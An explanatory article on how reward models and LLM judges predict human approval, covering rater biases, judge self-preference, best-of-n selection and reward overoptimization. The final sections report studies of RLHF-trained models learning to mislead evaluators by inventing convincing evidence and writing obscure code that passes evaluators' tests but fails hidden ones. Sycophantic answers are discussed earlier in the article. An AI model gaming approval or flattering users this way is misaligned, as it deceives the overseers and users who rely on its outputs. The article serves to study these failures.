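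The approval identity helps explain why this works if we treat the crowd as the evaluator. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if the city were the capital (t = 0.9), and 60% would answer yes if it weren't (f = 0.6). A majority says yes in either case, so what matters is whether the share is closer to 90% or 60%. People who aren't sure about the capital will predict a share between the two. The average prediction therefore also falls between them, and the actual share will be above it if the city is the capital and below it if it isn't. The first section corrected for a biased evaluator by measuring t and f on items that somebody had checked. Here the crowd's average prediction serves as the cutoff, so nobody has to check any items.

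Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, and on the prices of artworks. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

The rule depends on people knowing roughly how common a mistake is. If the average prediction had been that 55% would say yes, the actual 60% would have made "yes" surprisingly popular, and the rule would have produced the wrong answer. It also depends on some people knowing about Harrisburg. When t and f are equal because nobody has any evidence, the gap between the vote and the prediction is only noise.

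## Reward models and AI judges as forecasts of what raters will prefer

In Prelec's method, people predict each other's answers. AI companies need to predict people's verdicts on millions of chatbot answers, far more than people could predict themselves, so they train a *reward model* to do it. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The difference between two answers' numbers is a forecast of which answer a person would pick.

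*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for building a reward model. The developer writes guidelines for raters on what to look for, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Raters read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a language model to output a score that predicts these choices. This reward model can replace the raters when the developer trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

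### From a rater's choice to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that a rater picks A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change these probabilities. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good enough to use. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that raters often choose between two flawed answers, and the training data record only which one they preferred.

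The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, so training a reward model is like running a forecasting tournament in which every question is about which answer a rater will pick.

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5, which implies a 38% chance that the rater picks A. The rater picks A, so the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the gap between the forecast probability and 1, which is 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.31, to 1.31 for A and 1.19 for B. The forecast for A rises to 53%, and the loss for the same choice falls to 0.63.

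If many raters compare these two answers and 70% pick A, the upward and downward steps balance when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 70% forecast. In practice, training adjusts the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so one rater's choice also changes the scores of similar answers to other prompts. If A was longer than B, the update may raise the scores of long answers in general.

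The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. If A gives a dangerous dose of a drug and the rater doesn't notice, the calculation above is the same. The reward model can learn that a dose is wrong only if raters tend to reject answers that contain it. If three quarters of raters pick the right answer over a wrong one, the trained model scores the right answer 1.10 higher. But if the wrong answer is so well presented that 60% pick it, the model scores it 0.41 higher than the right one. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of raters won't fix this, because it only makes the 60% estimate more precise.

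### How well reward models predict raters

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately their choices can be forecast. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The limit on a forecaster's accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested, the calculation used for the TASTE researchers would imply that 84% of raters prefer the more popular answer in each pair, so a forecaster who always named that answer would be right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, raters could be unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree with each other 72.6% of the time, but the forecaster would be right only 72.6% of the time. So even someone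 who knew exactly how popular every answer was would correctly predict a random rater's choice only between 73% and 84% of the time.

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked two reward models against votes from Arena, a site where people compare AI answers. One was Arena's own model, trained on more than five million human choices, and the other was a smaller public model from Skywork. The table shows how often each model predicted the winner, based on 120 to 376 pairs per domain.

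| | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Li and colleagues left out ties, which makes the task easier because voters presumably call a tie when they see little difference. Even so, the public model was barely better than guessing on coding, where the margin of error is about seven points. Arena's model did much better in every domain, and outside math its accuracy was close to the rate at which OpenAI's raters agreed with each other. The voters and the raters answered different questions, so this doesn't show that Arena's model is near its limit. Votes on math may be easier to predict because when two solutions reach different results, voters can often check which is right.

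Errors on individual pairs can add up to large differences between rankings. When Li and colleagues used each of the two reward models to rank 18 AI systems on everyday questions, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer trying to find out which system people prefer would get very different answers from the two models.

Christian and colleagues found similar differences among ten public reward models, nine of them in the top twenty on a reward model benchmark. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. One model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE," "felicity" and "sonder." The rankings differed starkly, even among some models from the same developer, and the models overvalued common words.

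They also found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for certain groups, including "homosexuals," "Black people" and "Jews." They suggest this may be an unintended effect of training models to avoid harmful content. If answers that mention a group are often hateful, raters will reject many of them, and a model can reduce its loss by lowering the score of the group's name. It would then give lower scores to harmless answers that raters would have liked. More varied examples could fix this error, because the model mispredicts the raters, but they can't fix the dosage example, where the model predicts the raters accurately.

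### One score for raters who disagree

A single score per answer also hides who disagrees with whom. Oprea and Bâra note that some raters want a strict refusal to a risky-looking request, while others prefer a helpful redirection. If 70% of raters want the refusal, its score leads by 0.85. The lead would be the same if every rater were unsure and picked the refusal 70% of the time. In the first case, a developer could please nearly everyone by finding out which kind of user is asking, but the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

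With three or more answers, the scores can contradict the majority. Suppose people compare three answers to a programming question. A is a few lines of working code, B is the same code with an explanation, and C is a long tutorial. The preferences below are made up for illustration.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
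| 10% | C | B | A |
| 5% | B | A | C |

A majority of raters prefers answer A to B (55%) and to C (60%), but 90% prefer B to C. If raters see each pair equally often, B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 57.5%. The Bradley–Terry scores that minimize the loss make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so B gets the highest score. These scores imply that 57% of raters would pick B over A, when only 45% would.

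If the developer had never shown anyone the tutorial, A would have scored higher than B. So when raters disagree in this way, an answer's score depends partly on which alternatives it was compared with. A developer could avoid the problem by training separate reward models for experienced programmers and beginners, if it could tell which raters belonged to each group. Each model would predict its own group's preferences more accurately, but if neither group noticed a bug in the code, neither model would penalize it.

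Raters also combine several considerations into each choice. Oprea and Bâra list helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the label doesn't record these separately. If a rater picks the politer of two answers even though it is slightly less accurate, the reward model gets the same signal as if the rater had found it more accurate.

### What raters reward besides quality

Long answers often win comparisons, but this alone isn't evidence of bias, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To find out what raters are rewarding, researchers have to compare answers that differ in length or presentation but are otherwise as similar as possible.

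In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI systems that analyze data. Users submitted their own tasks and data, received two complete analyses and voted without knowing which system had written which. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 systems. The researchers recorded nine features of each analysis, including its number of pages, words, figures and tables, and the time the system took. They then estimated how each feature was related to the odds of winning, controlling for the other eight features and for which two systems were competing.

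Analyses with more figures and tables were more likely to win, and so were those that took longer to produce. The most common reason users gave for their choice was that the winner was more complete. The first two findings control for some systems being better overall, but not for one system doing better work on some tasks than on others. A good analysis may need more charts because it has more results to show. But users can see at a glance that a report has more charts, while checking its statistics takes time and expertise, so charts probably earn some votes even when they don't improve the analysis.

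Oprea and Bâra tested how much simple features help to predict raters' preferences. They trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and scored them by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. All ten scored below 0.74 when they used only the text. The best model reached 0.84 when Oprea and Bâra added each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how closely it matched the prompt. Some of these features are part of quality, since most people would count toxicity against an answer. Each feature had only a weak effect alone and mattered mainly in combination with others. For example, raters may welcome a refusal when the request is dangerous but find it annoying when the request is ordinary.

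Tone is harder to deal with than length because it can change what raters believe about the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, then asked people to mark specific errors as well as give overall ratings. Assertive wording skewed people's judgments of how often the answers were factually wrong. Telling raters to care more about accuracy wouldn't solve this, because they would still be less likely to notice errors in confident answers. In the approval identity, assertiveness raises f, the chance that a wrong answer wins approval, just as polish did for the physics answer.

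Agreement with the user can have a similar effect. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analyzed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer (one that agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy) to a correct one. When the rater is also the user, this preference is most likely to favor answers that repeat the rater's own mistakes, which the rater is least able to catch.

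These two studies used models and raters from 2023. Models now write more persuasively and make fewer simple mistakes, so both effects have probably changed in size, though it isn't obvious whether they have grown or shrunk.

### AI judges as second-hand forecasts

Developers use LLM judges in place of human raters because the judges are fast and cheap, and usually check them by measuring how often they agree with people. A judge used to find the better answer can go wrong because it fails to predict what people would prefer, or because people prefer the worse answer.

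Suppose that people pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and that a judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If the judge is equally likely to disagree with them whether they are right or wrong, it picks the better answer

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. But if it disagrees only when people are right, its accuracy falls to 60%, and if it disagrees exactly when they are wrong, its accuracy is 100%. The same rate of agreement with humans is therefore compatible with a mediocre judge and a perfect one.

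Sun and colleagues asked three LLM judges to compare 500 of the pairs that users had voted on. People chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges tended to prefer analyses where the system had used its tools more and generated more files. In their explanations, they emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

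A statistician might side with the judges in some of these disagreements, since checking a result is usually more useful than adding another chart. But heavy tool use is also a surface feature, because a system can run a lot of code and still misread the data. The judges' explanations are weak evidence too, because a judge can give a plausible reason for a choice it made on other grounds. Someone would have to check the analyses to find out who was right.

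LLM judges also have strong biases of their own. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compares five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The largest bias was toward formatting. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where zero means no bias, and mostly favored answers with markdown features such as headings and bullet points over plain prose. The order of the answers mattered much less, at 0.04 or below. Meta's Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five could tell padding from content to some extent, since they preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

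EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% after they changed the length. These rates need a baseline, because a judge that rates two answers about equally may reverse its choice even when the answers stay the same. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer judges may be more consistent.

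Developers can correct some of these biases without retraining the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's preference as a human preference plus a bonus for features such as length or formatting. In a simplified version, suppose people like two answers equally, but one is 200 words longer and the judge adds half a point for every extra 100 words. This one-point lead makes the judge pick the longer answer 73% of the time. If the developer estimates the bonus from a small set of human choices and subtracts it, the forecast falls to 50%. In tests with six judges and two sets of human ratings, the correction brought the judges' forecasts closer to people's verdicts.

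Maia Polo and colleagues stress that the correction should remove only the difference between the judge's preferences and people's. If people also like long answers, removing the judge's entire preference for length would make the judge agree with them less. This is right for predicting people's preferences, but it leaves the second error in place. A judge that had rated confident nonsense lower than people do would rate it higher after the correction. Someone who wants the better answer should estimate the bonus from verified answers instead of human choices.

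### Whether AI judges favor their own answers

Many developers use an LLM to judge its own answers against others. Arena (2026) reported in September that LLM judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do." If people picked a model's answers half the time, a 70% increase would mean that the model picked them 85% of the time. At 30%, the increase would bring the model's rate to 51%, changing a clear loss into a narrow win.

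Arena compared the judges with human voters, so its figure doesn't show how often the judges were wrong. A model might pick its own answer because it is correct, while the voters missed a mistake in the other answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using math problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models from 2024 compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's choice flipped.

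Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. In math comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the times it picked its own answer, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 95% of the times it did so. On the factual and programming questions, the two models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

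But when Qwen2.5-72B's own math answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both results can hold because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose there are 100 comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct, and the model's own answer is correct in 96 of them. If it picks its own answer in 94 of those 96 and in three or four of the other four, about 97% of its choices in its own favor are justified.

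This reassuring figure depends heavily on the opponents, which included models with only one or two billion parameters. Against an equally strong rival, the judge's own answer would be correct in about 50 of the 100 comparisons. If the judge picked itself at the same rates as before, it would do so correctly 49 times and wrongly 43 times, so only 53% of those choices would be justified. In the approval identity, t would be 0.98 and f would be 0.86, so the judge's verdict on its own work would be nearly useless. Developers mostly need judges to separate models of similar strength, so the 86% is probably more relevant to them.

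The 86% may not measure a preference for the model's own work, because a model that has made a mistake in a math problem may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Researchers can separate the two explanations by checking how often the judge picks other models' equally wrong answers to problems it got wrong itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often confused bias with real differences in quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw in earlier measurements of self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, and estimate that addressing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

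A developer whose judge favors its own writing could replace it with any equally capable model, but if the judge is repeating a mistake, the replacement will help only if it doesn't make the same one. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. We would expect this if many of the bad verdicts came from mistakes, since working through the problem again gives the judge a chance to find them.

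Mistakes in math can't explain everything, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Every judge favored itself, including some whose answers were among the weakest.

The judges can't all have been right about themselves. The positions from one to eight average 4.5, so the eight models' true positions must also average 4.5, whatever the correct order is. Each judge's rankings average 4.5 too, so a gap of 1.22 means that the judges placed themselves at about 3.4 on average, while the others placed them at about 4.7. The judges therefore overrated themselves by about one position on average, even if the other judges were poor judges of medicine.

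Other careful studies have found no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares answers from three models, using some judges from the same model families. After subtracting human ratings of the same answers and the average score from unrelated judges, the remaining preference for a judge's own family was less than 0.04 standard deviations in each case, which chance could easily explain. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges varied widely in how their raw scores for themselves compared with their scores for others. Kimi K2.6 scored itself 1.09 points higher than others, while a small Qwen model scored itself 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

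Self-preference therefore seems to occur in some settings but not all, and an average such as Arena's may be badly wrong for a particular judge. A developer who plans to rely on one judge should test it on the kind of answers it will grade, preferably with an answer key.

AI judges may prefer their own writing because they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people with some accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose linearly with that ability. If so, hiding the author's name would not be enough, because the judge could still respond to the style.

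Developers can avoid having a model judge itself by using a judge from another company, but this may not remove the bias. Many developers train new models on text that an existing model wrote. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favor such "student" models when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. A judge could therefore favor a competitor's model because it was trained on the judge's own writing. This is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference, since the developer would need to know where the competitor's training data came from.

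## What happens when outputs are selected for predicted approval

Developers use the scores of reward models and LLM judges to choose between answers. In *best-of-n* selection, a chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers. Both methods favor the answers with the highest predicted approval, which are also the ones whose scores are most likely to be too high.

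Hiring works the same way. An interviewer's ratings may be right on average, but the candidate rated highest out of fifty probably has real ability and also had a good day. A company that hires this candidate will usually find that they are not as good as their rating.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

We can write the verdict as V = Q + B, where Q is an answer's quality and B is its bias, meaning everything else that moves the verdict, such as length or a confident tone. We assume that Q and B are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because B averages zero across all answers, V is on average neither too high nor too low.

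The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so someone who could choose by Q would get an answer that averages 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. V has a variance of 2, so the highest V of sixteen averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Q and B contribute equally to the variance of V, so the answer with the highest V has an average quality of 1.25, and bias adds the other 1.25 to its score.

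The general rule needs two steps. If Q and B have variances σ_Q² and σ_B², the expected quality of an answer with verdict v is

v · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²),

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this case. The highest V of n answers averages m·√(σ_Q² + σ_B²), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Putting that in place of v gives an expected quality of

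m · σ_Q · [σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_B²)].

Choosing by Q would give m·σ_Q, so the chooser captures a share of the possible gain equal to the part in square brackets, which is also the correlation between V and Q. In the example this share is 0.71, whether the chooser picks from four answers or four thousand.

This model is fairly optimistic. Under it, choosing from more answers always improves quality, although a developer who looks only at V will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. The developer could correct the overstatement by halving every score, but the same answer would still score highest. No rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can change which answer is chosen.

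This optimistic result depends on B being independent of Q. Suppose that B has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with Q, perhaps because the chatbot argues hardest for its weakest answers. V then has a slightly negative correlation with Q, and the answer with the highest V out of sixteen is, on average, worse than one picked at random.

### When errors are rare but very large

The model also assumes that very large biases almost never occur. Suppose instead that one answer in 100 contains something that fools the evaluator, such as an invented source, which adds 10 to the answer's score, and that B is zero for the rest. The variance of B is almost unchanged, and the correlation between V and Q is still 0.71. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer.

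| Number of answers | Chosen by quality | Chosen by V, normal bias | Chosen by V, rare large bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 2.04 | 0.86 |

With four answers, the rare bias is nearly harmless because usually none triggers it. With a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and that answer wins however bad it is. Picking from 300 answers gives a worse result than picking from four. A developer who tested the judge only on sets of four would not see this, and would conclude that the rare bias was the safer kind.

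With 1,000 answers, about ten would have the flaw, and V would pick the best of those ten, so expected quality would return to about 1.5. Quality recovers only because every flaw is worth the same 10 points. If there are always rarer flaws worth more, the selected answer will tend to be the one with the biggest flaw, and its quality will be no better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof concerns *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while the quality of its answers stays about where it started, even if the developer penalizes it for moving away from its original behavior. If the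 errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the same kind of training improves quality, and can do so without limit.

### What judges gain in best-of-four tests

To predict how much choosing answers with a judge will improve them, a developer has to measure the correlation among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that the usual figure, measured across all answers, can be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Across all the answers, its scores had a 0.47 correlation with reference scores. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

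The 0.47 correlation mostly reflects differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge whose scores reflect this can have a high overall correlation even if it is poor at choosing among four answers to the same prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average score, the correlation was only 0.27.

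The formula predicts that a judge with a correlation of 0.27 will capture 27% of the gain. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt an identical score 67% of the time, so many of its choices were random. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain captured |
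|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share captured stays close to the correlation within prompts, as expected from the formula. The overall correlation would have overstated it for every judge. Rescaling the judges' scores to fit the reference raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but barely changed the share captured.

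These percentages may not measure quality, however. Landesberg takes the reference scores from an existing dataset without saying who assigned them, though one passage implies that people did. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) had earlier used Arena prompts with five matching model set-ups, and its reference scores came from GPT-5. If the later study reused those scores, it measured how well judges agree with another AI rating, and GPT-5.2 may have done best partly because it resembles GPT-5. But the main judge was the same version of GPT-5, and it would be odd for it to agree with its own ratings so much less than GPT-5.2 does.

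Landesberg's test on math problems avoids the difficulty because its reference is only whether an answer is correct. It covered 512 problems with 32 answers each. The correlation within problems was 0.30, and the judge captured only 30% of the possible gain. That 30% figure is better evidence about quality than the 21%.

Better scoring methods may help, but not reliably. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each alone, most of the ties disappeared, and the share of the gain it captured on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both figures. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the gain by scoring answers separately and 12% by comparing every pair. Separate scoring also did better in a small trial with GPT-5.

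Developers can also overestimate a judge by testing it on easy choices. Including the unhelpful answers in the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share captured from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

### How quality rises and then falls

Best-of-n selection can only pick from answers that the chatbot already writes, but reinforcement learning can push it toward answers that it would almost never have written. Researchers usually measure how much the chatbot has changed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and original chatbots give to the new chatbot's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 when n is 16.

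Gao and colleagues ran the classic study of what happens as optimization proceeds. They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, optimized a chatbot's answers for the smaller models' scores, and then checked how the large model scored those answers.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed

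- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it is pulled back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Returning to the starting level would take about 200 billion, so for these values best-of-n users would never see the full decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

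Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under that model quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the chatbot starts to write answers unlike any in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it is useful. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training them on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did barely better than guessing. Penalizing the chatbot for its KL divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

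Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance, the reinforcement learning formula implies that retraining adds β·d·ln k to the final score.

All of this concerns reward models that mispredict the evaluator. Gao and colleagues' experiment uses the large model's score as both the evaluator's verdict and the measure of quality, so the evaluator can't be wrong, which they name as the study's main limitation. If human raters overlooked a dangerous drug dose, the chatbot would learn to prescribe it more often, and the raters' approval would keep rising.

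Later tests have mostly confirmed the shape of the curves, but they have the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fit well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. The pattern of rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula.

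Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can usefully push with a given number of comparisons. In their model, where quality is normally distributed, no method can raise the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations at a KL divergence of K. Choosing the best of sixteen by quality itself gains 1.77, close to its limit of 1.92. The number of comparisons, M, sets a similar limit, so the best achievable gain grows roughly as

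√min(ln M, K).

A developer should therefore let K grow in line with ln M. Increasing K faster than that risks making answers worse, and collecting more data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although in several tests ln M without the square root fit about as well. The pattern held even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels, which suggests that it would survive careless rating, but random noise does not represent mistakes that most raters share.

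### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both real people's approval of outputs and whether the outputs were correct. They trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage and a question about it from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

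Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. But they had noticed that evaluators usually tried a few simple tests on each program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

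The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which model had produced an output. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

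| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the share of wrong outputs that people approved (f in the approval identity) rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 percentage points on programs.

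Evaluators make an error when they approve a wrong output or reject a correct one. If correctness stays the same, the change in approval plus the change in the error rate is therefore twice the change in approvals of wrong outputs, because the changes for correct outputs cancel. For programs, half of 14.3 + 14.4 is about 14.3, so essentially all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. For questions with the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points as a share of all answers and approvals of correct ones fell by 4.8, so people became worse at judging both wrong and correct answers.

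The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

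Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This supports their explanation that the models had learned to exploit the gap between the training reward and the truth.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but began to doubt it when they ran the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings.

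They first reproduced the original pattern on the question-answering task with the general reward model. Reward rose during training while correctness slipped. But the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The reason seems to be that the models lacked the text they needed. The training code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to 482 tokens each. GPT-4o judged that most of the shortened passages no longer contained the answer. When the answer is missing, a chatbot can do little but guess and then defend its guess persuasively. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, so they couldn't tell an invented quotation from a real one.

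Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version. They switched to a model that could take in the whole passage, also gave the passage to the reward model, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Reward and correctness then rose together. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, correctness dropped considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness didn't return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed.

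Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document. This defense has some force, because three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But the human evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The paper also presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

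The re-examination corrected only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators, so it shows that correctness can rise under better conditions but not whether people would have become easier to mislead. It didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

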